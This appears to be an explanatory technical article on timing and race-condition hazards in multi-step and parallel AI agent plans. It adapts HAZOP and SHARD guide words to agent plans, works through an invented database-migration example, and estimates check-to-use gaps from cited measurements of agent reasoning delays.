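# Timing and interleaving hazards in multi-step and parallel agent plans

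## Procedural hazard review, agent plans and race conditions

A timing hazard is a way for a plan to cause harm through the moment, length or order of its steps, even though each step is correct in itself. For example, someone may open the right valve too soon, or one person's work may undo another's although both did their jobs properly. Chemical engineers have searched written procedures for such faults since the 1960s with a method called procedural HAZOP (hazard and operability study). A closely related fault in software is the race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first. Timing hazards and race conditions both matter for AI agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task by reading and changing files, databases and other systems. Several agents may work on one plan at the same time, while the person who approves the plan may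 see only a list of steps.

### How a procedural HAZOP works

Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides *HAZOP*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, trace the HAZOP method to the chemical company ICI in 1963. The process-safety consultants Bridges and Clark (2011) write in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes* that the version for written procedures is the oldest form. It grew out of asking, for each step, what happens if the operator skips it or does it wrong.

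A team does the review in a series of meetings. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) put the team at about five to eight people, including engineers, managers and plant operators, under an independent chair who knows the method well. When the review covers a procedure, Bridges and Clark want at least two operators at the meetings, one senior and one junior.

The team first splits the procedure into single actions, since one written step may contain several, and states the intention of each. The international standard for the method, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), calls this the "design intent", the behaviour that the designer wants or specifies. The chair then goes through a list of guide words, each a short prompt for one type of departure from the intention. They include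 NO, MORE, LESS and REVERSE, with EARLY and LATE for clock time and BEFORE and AFTER for sequence. For each word, the team asks whether the departure could really happen, what would cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards are already in place. If the safeguards are inadequate, the team also chooses an action and a person responsible for it. Each answer has its own column on the worksheet.

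Bridges and Clark reproduce a worksheet row from a refinery procedure for the loss of cooling water. Step 2 tells operators to shut off the feed to two reactors, and step 3 tells them to stop the pump that delivers the feed. The deviation was "step performed wrong", meaning an operator closes the feed valves while the pump is still running. The pump then pushes against a closed line, its seal may fail, and the leak may catch fire. The team identified the cause as the procedure listing the two steps in the wrong order. It listed operators' usual practice of stopping the pump first as a safeguard, and recommended moving step 3 ahead of step 2.

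When Phillips rebuilt its polyethylene plant in Pasadena, Texas, after the 1989 accident, a team reviewed about 700 steps of the startup, shutdown and maintenance procedures using the full set of guide words. Bridges and Clark report that this took two and a half weeks of meetings at 40 hours a week, or a little under nine minutes a step. A plant uses such a procedure many times, but an agent's plan may run only once, minutes after somebody approves it, so any review has to take far less time.

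Bridges and Clark are explicit that the team meets to work out which accidents become possible when people fail to follow the procedure, not to make sure that the procedure is accurate. They put the chance that a worker makes a mistake in following a procedure above 1 in 100, and as high as 1 in 10 per task when fatigue, haste and lack of practice combine. The refinery row shows that a team can also catch steps written in the wrong order, but the guide words mainly direct attention to people who deviate from the written procedure. Concurrent agents add a different failure, in which every actor follows its instructions and their combined actions still do damage.

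### How an agent carries out a plan

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and everything observed so far, reasons about what to do next, and writes a tool call, which is a request to read or change something outside the model. Other software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share the same systems, describes tool calls as the only way an agent observes or changes those systems, and divides the calls into reads and writes.

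Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, put one turn of the loop in a formula:

Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

Here *d* is the tool, *u* its arguments, *s* the state of the environment before the call, *f* the feedback that the agent receives and *s′* the state after the call. The next turn starts from *s′*. This notation lets the environment change only when the agent calls a tool, so it cannot represent a colleague editing the same file between calls. In the survey's text, however, Xu and colleagues name race conditions under parallel execution among the core bottlenecks once agents run long chains of calls that write.

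Information an agent has read stays in its context unchanged, even if the source changes. If an agent reads a setting as 5 and somebody else then changes it to 8, the agent will keep reasoning from the old value unless it gets an update. *CoAgent* gives two ways to provide one. The software that runs the agent can trigger a fresh read, or it can push a message about the change into the context.

In the simple loop, an agent makes one call, waits for the result and then makes the next. Asynchronous calls and subagents break that pattern. An asynchronous call lets the agent continue before the work it started has finished. For example, it can start a long file copy, receive a job number immediately and do other work while the copy runs. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task, often in parallel with other subagents. An agent might give the tests to one subagent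 and the documentation to another, then collect both results.

Subagents have separate contexts, so one does not automatically know what another has read or decided, but they often work in the same environment. Shared state is anything that more than one agent or process can read or change, such as project files, database rows or the configuration of a cluster (a group of computers that run applications together). Agents can interfere with one another through shared state even when they exchange no messages.

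### Races, gaps and orders

Computer science has had a vocabulary for such interference since long before language models.

A *race condition* occurs when the result depends on an order or timing that nobody controls. Suppose a stock sheet on a shared drive shows 40 boxes. One clerk takes in a delivery of 10 and another a delivery of 5. Both open the sheet and see 40. The first saves 50, and the second saves 45. Each did the sum correctly, but the sheet is now 10 boxes short. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on software that coordinates agents, defines the same pattern for agents, in which two agents read the same version of something, each prepares a valid change, and the second saves without rereading after the first has saved, so one change silently overwrites the other.

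An *interleaving* is one particular order in which the steps of several concurrent actors take place. Each clerk opens the sheet and then saves it, so the two clerks' four steps can be ordered in six ways. In two of these, one clerk finishes before the other starts, and the sheet ends at the correct 55. The other four lose a delivery. A test run may happen to follow one of the two correct orders and miss the error, which is one reason races are hard to find by testing.

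The *check-to-use gap* is the time between observing a fact and acting on it. In a well-known file-system example, a program with administrator rights writes to a file on behalf of an ordinary user. The program first checks that the user may write to the file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to the system's password file. The check was correct when it ran, but the program now overwrites the passwords. Security engineers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. An ordinary change at the wrong moment can do the same harm without an attacker.

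A step's *read set* contains the things it depends on, and its *write set* contains the things it changes. A command that copies report.txt to archive.txt has report.txt in its read set and archive.txt in its write set. A first guess at a read set often leaves something out. For example, a command that deletes every file ending in .log depends on the list of names in the folder when it runs, so it also deletes a log file that a colleague added a second earlier.

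One step *happens before* another, in the technical sense, when something forces the first to finish before the second starts. On a Unix command line, joining two commands with a double ampersand (&&) creates this relation, because the second starts only after the first has finished successfully. Running the same commands in two separate windows does not, even if the user presses Enter in the first window a moment earlier. Numbering the steps in a plan does not create the relation either, unless a single actor works through them in order or some mechanism enforces the order.

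### One actor, one list

A guide-word review of a procedure normally assumes that one actor, or one crew acting as one, follows one list, and that the world changes only through the steps on it. This assumption seldom needs stating in a plant. Bridges and Clark have the team define the starting conditions for step 1, so the team can work out the state of the plant at any later step by following the list. Their guide phrase "out of sequence" refers to a place in that list.

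BSI's *BS IEC 61882* (2001), the British printing of the standard's first edition, acknowledges that HAZOP considers the parts of a system individually, that a serious hazard sometimes lies in the interaction between several parts, and that the method leaves out activities missing from the document under review. For interactions it recommends other techniques, such as fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of causes. According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), the first edition states that missing activities are "not considered", while the second states only that they may be overlooked. The second edition also offers a partial remedy in the form of a few general guide words and a closing "common sense check" with a checklist.

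But a team can set aside this default assumption. IEC calls for the system description to cover interactions with other systems, with users and possibly with the environment. Haugen and Rausand's alternative guide words for procedures include "interference effects from others", for cases where other people's simultaneous tasks are likely to affect the work, usually because the tasks share the same space. The method therefore allows for concurrency, but it offers much less guidance on how to analyze it, because a single prompt about interference does not identify which of the many possible orders to examine.

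Bridges and Clark advise teams not to analyse steps that begin with "ensure", "check" or "verify", since these will turn up anyway as safeguards against errors in other steps. The consultancy Safety Solutions agrees in its post *How to Run an Efficient Procedural HAZOP Without Missing Real Risks*, and asks what it would mean to check "too soon" that a controller is in automatic mode. The question is fair for a lone operator at a panel, because the controller stays as the operator left it. But when other actors can touch the controller, a check comes too soon if the thing checked can change before anyone relies on it. The advice saves time in a refinery, but a reviewer of agent plans who followed it would skip the steps where check-to-use gaps begin.

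### An invented example: the orders migration

The following case is invented. A web shop keeps its orders in a table. One column, *address*, holds the whole delivery address as one line of text, and the shop wants to replace it with two columns, *street* and *city*. The old version of the shop's application reads and writes only *address*, while the new version reads and writes only *street* and *city*. A lead agent draws up a plan for three subagents. According to the plan's summary, the table has 2 million rows and the old version of the application is the only program that uses *address*. At 10:00 a person reads the plan and approves it. The subagents start together, and the shop stays open throughout.

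| Step | Action | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Check the free space on the backup disk | Free space | Nothing |
| A2 | Start a copy of the orders table to a backup file (an asynchronous call; the copying takes about 20 minutes) | Every row and column of the table | Backup file |
| A3 | Look up whether the copy has finished | Status of the copy job | Nothing |
| A4 | Enter "backup done" in a shared plan file | Result of A3 | Plan file |
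| B1 | Look up the table's columns and row count | Table structure, row count | Nothing |
| B2 | Add *street* and *city*, then fill them from *address* | *address* in every row | Table structure, *street* and *city* in every row |
| B3 | Check that no row lacks a street or a city | *street* and *city* in every row | Nothing |
| B4 | Drop the column *address* | Result of B3 | Table structure, *address* in every row (deletes it) |
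| C1 | Check that the columns *street* and *city* exist | Table structure | Nothing |
| C2 | Start the new application | Release package, result of C1 | Cluster configuration |
| C3 | Send customers to the new application | Health status of the new application | Routing setting |
| C4 | Shut down the old application | Routing setting | Cluster configuration |

The approver assumes that certain steps will happen in a particular order. The copy that A2 starts should finish before B2 begins to alter the table. B2 should finish before C2 starts, because the new application needs filled columns. C4 should come before B4, because the old application fails when it looks for a column that no longer exists.

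Nothing in the plan forces any of this. Subagent A enters "backup done" in the plan file, but subagent B has no step that reads the file. C1 doesn't ensure that C waits for B to finish, because it passes as soon as B2 has created the two columns, which may be long before B2 has filled them. The old application also changes the data, though it has no list of steps. It adds a row with an *address* but no *street* or *city* whenever a customer places an order.

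Each subagent runs its own steps in order, but the twelve steps could still interleave in 34,650 ways (12!/(4!)³), even if every step were instantaneous. Many of these interleavings are harmless. A reviewer who applies the guide word BEFORE to each step on B's list will find B4 in its proper place, after B2 and B3, and nothing on the list that leads to C4.

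## What early, late, too long, before and after mean when steps overlap

Step B4 of the migration, which drops the *address* column, may be in the right place on subagent B's list and still come too early for step C4 on subagent C's list. A reviewer who calls a step "too early" therefore also has to name the event it comes too early for, and when several actors work at once, the reviewer can no longer identify that event from their separate lists.

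### The timing words in the standard

In the IEC standard, a team applies each guide word to the properties of one part of the system. A step in an operating sequence counts as a part, and its properties are the features that identify it, such as what it takes in, does and produces. A separate table for timing words briefly defines EARLY and LATE as "relative to the clock time" and BEFORE and AFTER as relating to "order or sequence".

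EARLY and LATE describe faults in clock time, while BEFORE and AFTER describe faults in order. If a crew begins a startup at nine instead of ten and does everything else as written, each step is EARLY and none is BEFORE. If the crew starts on time but swaps two one-minute steps, the swap is a case of BEFORE, even though each step moves by only a minute.

TOO LONG appears in neither table. The nearest basic word is MORE, which IEC defines as a quantitative increase and which a team could apply to a step's duration. IEC also lets a team add its own words if it chooses them before the examination begins. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), another hazard analysis method, lists "applied too long" among the standard ways a control action can be unsafe. TOO LONG is worth listing separately for overlapping plans because overlap depends on how long steps last.

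A step that takes time has a start and an end, and this complicates BEFORE and AFTER. Take two steps X and Y that belong to different actors. X comes before Y, in the strict sense, only if

end(X) ≤ start(Y).

The starts and ends of two steps, X and Y, can fall in six orders. In one, X finishes before Y starts, in another, Y finishes before X starts, and in the other four the steps overlap. X starts first in three orders, but in two of those it is still running when Y starts. A reviewer who checks only that X starts first would therefore accept two orders in which Y works on something unfinished.

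### Relative to what?

Suppose subagent C begins step C2, which starts the new application, at 10:02. Whether that is early depends on which of five reference points the reviewer uses.

The first is the plan's list order, which a procedural HAZOP usually uses as its reference. C2 comes after C1 and before C3, as written, so by this measure nothing is wrong.

An outside deadline is a time limit imposed from outside the plan, such as the expiry of a password, the hours of a maintenance window or the opening of a stock exchange. Suppose the shop's database engineer is on duty from 10:30 until noon, and the shop wants all risky changes made in those hours. C2 is then 28 minutes early. This is clock time in the standard's sense, but a reviewer will miss it unless the plan lists the engineer's hours.

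Another reference point is the completion of an earlier call. A call returns when the agent gets an answer, and it completes when the work is done. For an ordinary call, these happen at the same time. The asynchronous call A2 returns a job number within a second, but the copying ends about 20 minutes later, at about 10:20. C2 doesn't need the backup, but B2 does. A rule that B2 must wait "until A2 has come back" would delay B2 by only one second, so it could start before the backup is finished.

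The reviewer can also measure C2 against another actor's step. At 10:02 subagent B has probably filled only a small share of the 2 million rows. If customers reach the new application at that point, most of them will find orders without an address, so C2 is much too early relative to the end of B2, a step that does not appear on C's list.

The last is the observation or approval the step relies on. C2 relies on C1, which found the two columns a minute earlier, and on the approval a person gave at 10:00. Both are recent. If C2 ran at 11:30 instead, it would have the same place on the list but rely on a 90-minute-old approval.

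The same start time is therefore correct according to the list, early for the engineer and subagent B, and prompt relative to the check and the approval. A worksheet entry such as "C2, EARLY: no hazard" is useful only if it also names the reference point.

### The guide words against five reference points

The table below combines the five words with the five reference points. EARLY and LATE describe an amount of time, BEFORE and AFTER describe only order, and TOO LONG describes the time between a step's start and end. For a fixed clock time, BEFORE means the same as EARLY and AFTER the same as LATE, so those rows are merged. Each answer from the migration is one of several examples.

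| Reference point | Guide word | The reviewer's question | An answer from the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| List order | EARLY | Does the step need a pause after the one above it? | C3 may follow C2 by a second, while the new application is still loading. |
| | LATE | What can go wrong if the actor lingers before this step? | Until C4, customers with a page still open in the old application go on writing *address*. |
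| | TOO LONG | Which steps wait for this one, and which do not? | B3 and B4 wait while B2 fills 2 million rows. The steps of A and C do not. |
| | BEFORE | Can the actor do this step ahead of one listed above it? | If C4 came ahead of C3, customers would reach an application that no longer runs. |
| | AFTER | Can the actor do this step behind one listed below it? | If B3 came after B4, it could find a missing city when the table no longer holds the address. |
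| Outside deadline | EARLY, BEFORE | Can the step take effect before the permitted time? | B4 could drop the column at 10:20, before the engineer comes on duty. |
| | LATE, AFTER | Can the step take effect once the time has run out? | C3 could switch customers over at 12:05, when the engineer has left. |
| | TOO LONG | Can the step start in time and run past the deadline? | B2 could start at 11:50 and still be filling rows at noon. |
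| Completion of an earlier call | EARLY | Does the actor look for the result while the work is still running? | A3 may run a second after A2 returns and find the copy unfinished. |
| | LATE | How long after completion does the actor use the result? | If A3 runs at 11:00, A4 reports a backup that is at least 40 minutes old. |
| | TOO LONG | What if the work takes much longer than the plan assumes? | If the copy takes 50 minutes, anyone who allowed 20 will start B2 in the middle of it. |
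| | BEFORE | Can this step change something that the earlier work still needs? | B2 can alter the table while the copy job is still reading it. |
| | AFTER | Must this step catch the earlier work while it runs? | No step in this plan has to. A step that cancelled the copy would. |
| Another actor's step | EARLY | Can this step start when the other is half done? | C1 passes as soon as B2 has created the columns, although most rows are still empty. |
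| | LATE | What can others change while this step waits? | Every order placed through the old application between B2 and C3 lacks a street and a city. |
| | TOO LONG | Which steps of other actors can begin and end during this one? | B2, B3 and B4 could all run while the backup is copying. |
| | BEFORE | Can this step overtake one that it should follow? | B4 can drop *address* before C4 shuts down the old application. |
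| | AFTER | Can this step fall behind one that it should precede? | A4 can report the backup after B4 has already dropped the column. |
| Observation or approval | EARLY | Does the step follow the approval so fast that nobody can take it back? | B2 may already be running when the approver spots a mistake at 10:02. |
| | LATE | How old is the observation or approval when the step takes effect? | B4 may act on B3's result minutes after new orders have made it wrong. |
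| | TOO LONG | Does the step outlast the fact on which it rests? | A1 found enough disk space at 10:00, but the copy goes on writing until 10:20. |
| | BEFORE | Can the step run ahead of a check that should cover it? | C2 can start the new application before B3 has looked for empty fields. |
| | AFTER | Can the step run after somebody has withdrawn the approval? | If the approver calls a halt at 10:10, subagent C has no step that would pick up the message. |

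Some cells will be empty for any given step. The IEC standard treats this as normal for every HAZOP. It describes the guide words and properties as a matrix in which some combinations give no credible deviation, and it advises the study leader to choose the useful combinations in advance.

A reviewer has to choose which questions to ask before the plan starts. Twelve steps and 23 rows make 276 questions, which would take more than an hour and a half at 20 seconds each. The section on finding dangerous orders before a plan runs explains how to narrow them down.

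BEFORE and AFTER are also partly redundant. "B4 before C4" and "C4 after B4" describe the same fault, so a reviewer who applies both words to one list finds each swapped pair twice. When the two steps are on different lists, a reviewer who has only one of the lists may miss the pair.

### How engineers adapted the words to computers

Engineers applied HAZOP to computer systems long before AI agents existed. IEC lists programmable electronic systems (control equipment that runs on software) among HAZOP's applications, and one of its worked examples is an automatic train protection system. For a computer-based system, IEC expects the team to examine communication, interfaces and data processing in each part, where a chemical team would examine pressure and temperature.

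The most detailed account of what the timing words mean in software comes from Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York. Pumfrey worked on the problem at about the time that the British Ministry of Defence first proposed HAZOP as a method it could require on defence projects. His own variant is called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). A SHARD analyst examines the flows of information between the components of a system. Each transmission is a "service", the delivery of a piece of information with a particular value at a particular time, and five guide words cover the ways it can fail:

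- *Omission*: the service never takes place.
- *Commission*: a service takes place when nobody required it.
- *Early*: the service takes place sooner than intended.
- *Late*: the service takes place later than intended.
- *Value*: the information is wrong.

In 1999, Pumfrey distinguished two senses of *early* and *late*. A service can be early or late in the absolute sense, compared with a real-time deadline, or in the relative sense, compared with other events or communications in the system. The table above divides the relative sense into four.

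Pumfrey also found that these terms overlap. If a system should produce events A, B, C and D in that order but produces A, B, D, C, an analyst can say that C was late, that D was early, or that C was omitted and followed by an unwanted D. In a system that works in fixed cycles, an event delayed within its cycle is a timing failure, but one delayed into the next cycle is an omission in the first cycle and a commission in the second. Pumfrey accepts any of these labels as long as the analyst labels similar cases the same way.

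A trial on a warship was a harder test of the labels. The system had to stop two launchers at opposite ends of a frigate from firing at the same moment, since their missiles could cross paths above the ship. The two launcher controllers coordinated by exchanging a sequence of messages. The engineers debated how to describe a faulty exchange and concluded that omission and commission together can describe any corrupt sequence, while early and late alone sometimes cannot. A reviewer who used only the timing words to check two agents that coordinate by messages would therefore miss a message that never arrives.

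Pumfrey's early tables also distinguish two ways of passing data. In a *channel*, the reader cannot go on until the writer has delivered, so a late writer holds up the reader and the delay is easy to notice. In a *pool*, the writer overwrites a stored value and readers take whatever is there at any time, so a late writer holds up nobody and the readers go on using old data. Pumfrey's table therefore translates LATE as "old data" for a pool.

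Most shared state works like a pool. An agent that reads a file, a database row or a routing setting gets an answer immediately, whether or not another agent has finished updating it. If one agent updates the state late, the next agent can therefore read a wrong value. Pumfrey calls this the transformation of a deviation. A component may calculate correctly from out-of-date data, yet its output no longer matches the real world. A reviewer who looks only for delays in the second agent's work will miss the problem, because its read was not delayed.

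Another adaptation, HAZOP-UML, applies guide words to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a notation for designing software. Its sequence diagrams show the messages that pass between people and components, with time running down the page. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) uses them for robots that work close to people. BEFORE and AFTER refer to the order of messages, while EARLY and LATE refer to clock time, as in the standard.

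Guiochet also applies EARLY to preconditions, the conditions that must hold before an interaction may begin. There it means that the system evaluates the condition too soon for correct synchronization with the environment. Step C1 of the migration fits this definition closely. It checks the right condition, whether the columns exist, but too soon for the result to establish that subagent C can safely go on. Some HAZOP practitioners leave "check" steps out of the review (see Section 1), but in HAZOP-UML the analyst examines them for this fault.

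### How well the computing versions worked

Pumfrey tried SHARD in four main case studies, with encouraging but limited results. In one, a team of five analyzed seven information flows in two days, in an aircraft subsystem that provided test functions and collected maintenance data. They found every safety-related failure that an earlier analysis by another method had listed for those flows, and they confirmed a suspected hazard that it had not described. Some of the team had worked on the earlier analysis, so the comparison was not independent. The team also thought SHARD would be substantially more expensive than the older method.

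Two researchers spent about 300 hours studying a computer-assisted braking system and covered 73 deviations on nine main data flows. That is roughly four hours per deviation, although they repeated much of the work when they changed the design. In a separate trial on an aircraft project at British Aerospace Airbus, the analysts found a fault that the project's developers had discovered only in rig testing. The analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that followed, but Pumfrey warns that this one lucky find distorts the figure.

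None of these trials compared teams with and without the timing words, so they don't show how much the words themselves contributed. They do support two practical warnings, the first about tables such as the one above. Pumfrey's first version included a detailed table giving each guide word a precise meaning for every combination of data type and communication method. The aircraft team kept disputing the entries, went back over finished pages whenever an entry changed, and eventually asked for the plain failure classes instead. Pumfrey concluded that guide words serve mainly to start a discussion. A reviewer of agent plans should therefore use the 23 questions as prompts, and can reword them to suit the step.

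The other warning comes from the braking study. Pumfrey had assumed that analysts could examine the application software by itself and leave the operating system and hardware to somebody else. But several of the braking system's safety features depended on the exact timing of tasks that could interrupt one another and on rounds of voting between three processors, so he rejected the assumption. The researchers then noted where task scheduling could contribute to a hazard and left the details to other analyses. In an agent plan, the counterpart of scheduling is the software that decides when each subagent runs and when its calls take effect. A written plan usually leaves this out, and a reviewer who followed the braking team's example would write "depends on scheduling" at the dangerous points and leave the details to another analysis.

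Guiochet counts the deviations and hazards that analysts found by applying HAZOP-UML to three robots. These counts show that analysts can complete the method on real designs, but they cannot show how many hazards it missed. According to LAAS, the French research laboratory where Guiochet developed the method, it is now used in industry and has been used in several European and French robot projects, including one on a robot that helps people walk. LAAS no longer supports the method's software tool.

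### Guide words and AI agents

Nobody seems to have published a trial of the timing guide words on an AI agent's plan, though a recent one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest work either uses a different method or mentions HAZOP without applying it. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among risk-management strategies that developers might borrow for systems built on language models, but gives only a general definition of the method.

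*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) goes further with STPA, in which the analyst maps who controls what in a system and looks for control actions that could lead to a loss. A tool built on two Claude models working together analysed itself. It produced a list of hazards, each linked to the losses it could cause and graded for confidence, and one safety constraint for every unsafe control action. Two of the hazards involve time. In one, the tool carries details from an earlier session into the current analysis. In the other, it presents the result of a single run as if a second run would give the same answer. Both would matter if a language model did the guide-word review of a plan, since details from an old session could end up in the worksheet and another run might produce a different one. This is one tool's analysis of itself, though, and producing a list of hazards doesn't show that the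 list is complete.

*ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that take instructions in ordinary language, argues against this approach because the usual methods start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", and look up the risks of each. A robot that obeys open-ended requests has no such list, because each request creates new behaviour. Reviewing the plan itself avoids part of this problem, since the agent has written down the steps for this one task and the reviewer can question them. The problem returns when the agent changes its plan while working, because the guide-word answers then apply to steps it may no longer take.

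The extended table therefore rests on analogy with chemical plants, aircraft, warships and robots. No measurement yet shows that reviewers who use it find more timing hazards in agent plans than reviewers who read the plan carefully without it.

### When no step deviates

Even well-chosen guide words can miss hazards, because the team uses each word to look for a step that departs from its intention, and some harmful runs contain no such step.

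Suppose the migration goes exactly as the approver hoped. The backup finishes at 10:20. B2 starts at 10:21 and has filled every row by 10:30, and B3 finds no gaps at 10:31. By 10:34, subagent C has started the new application, moved the customers over and shut down the old one. No new orders arrive in this time. But at 10:24, B2 fills the *street* and *city* of one customer's order from a delivery address that contains a mistake. She corrects the mistake at 10:27 in the old application, which writes only *address*. B4 then drops *address* at 10:35, deleting the only correct copy, and her parcel goes to the wrong house. The backup doesn't help because it finished before she made the correction.

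The steps followed all three orderings the approver had assumed. B3 checked what it was instructed to check. The customer used the shop normally, and her action was not on any list of steps.

A reviewer with the extended table could reach this case by treating the customer's correction as "another actor's step" and placing it after B2. But the reviewer would first have to think of that correction, out of everything that customers, staff and programs might do that morning. The harm also requires B2, the correction and B4 to happen in that order. The shop can still repair the row after the correction if nobody drops the column, and it loses nothing when B4 drops the column if nobody has made a correction. A reviewer who asks about only two steps at a time can therefore judge each pair tolerable and pass the plan.

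If the intention of B4 had been worded more fully, as "drop *address* once every row's street and city match it", then dropping the column after an unnoticed correction would be a deviation, and a guide word could expose it. But whoever writes that fuller intention has already thought of the hazard before the guide words are applied. IEC places the verification of the design intent outside the HAZOP study and asks the study leader only to make sure that the intent is accurate enough to proceed.

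SHARD partly remedies this by having the analyst ask, before using any guide word, whether the intended operation is itself safe. Pumfrey reminds analysts that a specification may be faulty. This is the right question for the customer's lost correction, but the analyst asks it about one flow of information at a time, and each flow in the migration is safe by itself. IEC acknowledges a related weakness in its second edition. Primatech quotes its warning that in a highly interlinked system a team may fail to follow every consequence through, and that "a more rigorous event analysis might be required".

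A team can wrongly dismiss such a hazard when filling in the worksheet. In both HAZOP and SHARD, analysts look for a credible cause of each deviation and set aside any deviation without one. In a plant, the cause of a mistimed step is usually human error or failed equipment. But in a plan with several actors, steps can happen in a harmful order without any error, whenever nothing prevents it. The section on parallel agents describes an experiment that measured this with real agents. A reviewer who writes "no credible cause" because every subagent reliably follows its instructions will drop the hazard from the worksheet. The reviewer should instead keep the row and enter "nothing forces the order" as the cause.

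## Checks that go stale before the agent acts

In the migration, a customer may place an order through the old application just after step B3 has checked for empty fields. Step B4 then deletes the only record of where to send the parcel. This can happen with only one agent, because the data can change in the seconds between the agent's check and the action that relies on it.

### The Unix file race and its cures

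The attack on the password file in Section 1 works because the program uses the file's name twice, once to check and once to write, and Unix looks up the name separately each time.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that operate web browsers, describes two ways operating systems prevent this race. A program can bind to the object by opening the file once, receiving a handle to that particular file, and using the handle for both the check and the write. An attacker may still redirect the file's name, but the program no longer uses the name. Or the program can combine the check and the use in one indivisible operation. For example, a program that needs a new temporary file should ask the system to create it only if the name is free, which leaves no gap between checking the name and creating the file.

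Binding guarantees that the program acts on the object it checked, but the object's contents can still change. Joining the check to the action also protects against changed contents, if the system carrying out the action can test the condition itself. Agents can use versions of both fixes, with the same limits.

### Why reasoning time widens the gap

A conventional program usually acts within a fraction of a second of its check, but an agent has to wait while its model reasons and writes the next call. The page, file or database can change during that wait, and browsers offer no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while it decides.

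In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between a desktop agent's screenshot and the action the agent based on it. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and worked through ten tasks on one virtual machine. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer jobs such as managing files and using a browser. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The sample is small, but other measurements are similar. Xu cites a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds from a study of Android phones, and Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds.

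The gap can also span several steps. If an agent reads a price at step 2 of its plan and buys at step 9, the gap includes all the reasoning and calls in between.

### The same action, a different target

Most changes during the gap do no harm. A clock on the page ticks forward, or a colleague edits a file that the agent never uses. Jiang and colleagues state formally which changes count. Let *s_c* be the state of the page at check time, *s_u* its state at use time and *a* the action the agent has chosen. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the concrete element or value that *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

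s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

Suppose an agent plans to click a point on the screen. When it checks, the point is on a link to an article, but by the time it clicks, a subscription button has appeared over the link. The agent clicks the planned point and presses the button instead. The second half of the condition implies the first, since the target can't differ unless the state does.

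The condition depends on how fully the reviewer describes the target. If an agent decides to buy a ticket at $500 and the price rises to $700 before the click, the "Buy" button is still the same, so the target has changed only if "the thing the action refers to" includes the price. The reviewer therefore has to put everything in the step's read set into Bind, and will miss the fault if the price is left out.

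An expired password doesn't fit this condition well, because the agent still types the intended password into the intended field. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that operate computer screens, covers this case by defining an action as stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is invalid on the screen where it takes effect.

### How likely is a change during the gap?

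A simple formula gives a first estimate. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per second, and the gap lasts Δ seconds. Cut the gap into *n* short slices. Each slice contains a change with a probability of about λΔ/*n*, so the whole gap stays quiet with a probability of about (1 − λΔ/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λΔ). The chance of at least one change is therefore

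1 − exp(−λΔ).

The table shows what this means for a gap of a tenth of a second and for the average and longest gaps on Xu's desktop.

| Average rate of relevant changes | 0.1 seconds | 6.51 seconds | 13.23 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 0.003% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| One a minute | 0.2% | 10% | 20% |
| One every ten seconds | 1% | 48% | 73% |

If the web shop takes one order a minute through the old application, and subagent B takes 6.51 seconds to get from B3's check to B4's effect, the chance that an order slips in and loses its address is about 10%. The risk adds up over a task. At one change a minute, an agent that takes 20 steps, each with a gap of 6.51 seconds, has an 89% chance of meeting at least one change. With gaps of 0.1 seconds, the chance is 3%.

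The rate λ should count only changes to the step's read set. On a page where an advertisement reloads every ten seconds and the price changes once an hour, an agent that needs only the price has a 0.2% chance of acting on an outdated price. But the chance that *something* on the page changes during the gap is 48%. An automatic check that reacted to every change would stop almost half of the clicks to prevent an error that would affect about one in 550.

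The formula assumes that changes come at random, which is reasonable for orders from many independent customers. It underestimates the risk from a banner that changes every five seconds, because a gap of 6.51 seconds is certain to contain a change, while the formula gives only 73%. Web pages also tend to change most just after the agent's own click, while the new content loads, and that is when the agent takes its next screenshot. The formula fits worst when an attacker times a change to make the agent go wrong.

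### Exposed sequences of tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for check-to-use gaps between separate tool calls in agents that read emails, calendars, bank records and chat messages. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 66 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an existing set of agent tasks. They left out tasks that test resistance to planted instructions and tasks with fewer than two calls. AgentDojo supplies a correct sequence of calls for each task. Lilienthal and Hong read every sequence and labelled 56 of the 66 tasks as exposed, meaning that an earlier call reads something that a later call assumes to be unchanged.

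They then tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In the first, a model rewrote the user's request to discourage risky plans, for example by asking the agent to confirm the state right before acting. This reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53 out of 66.

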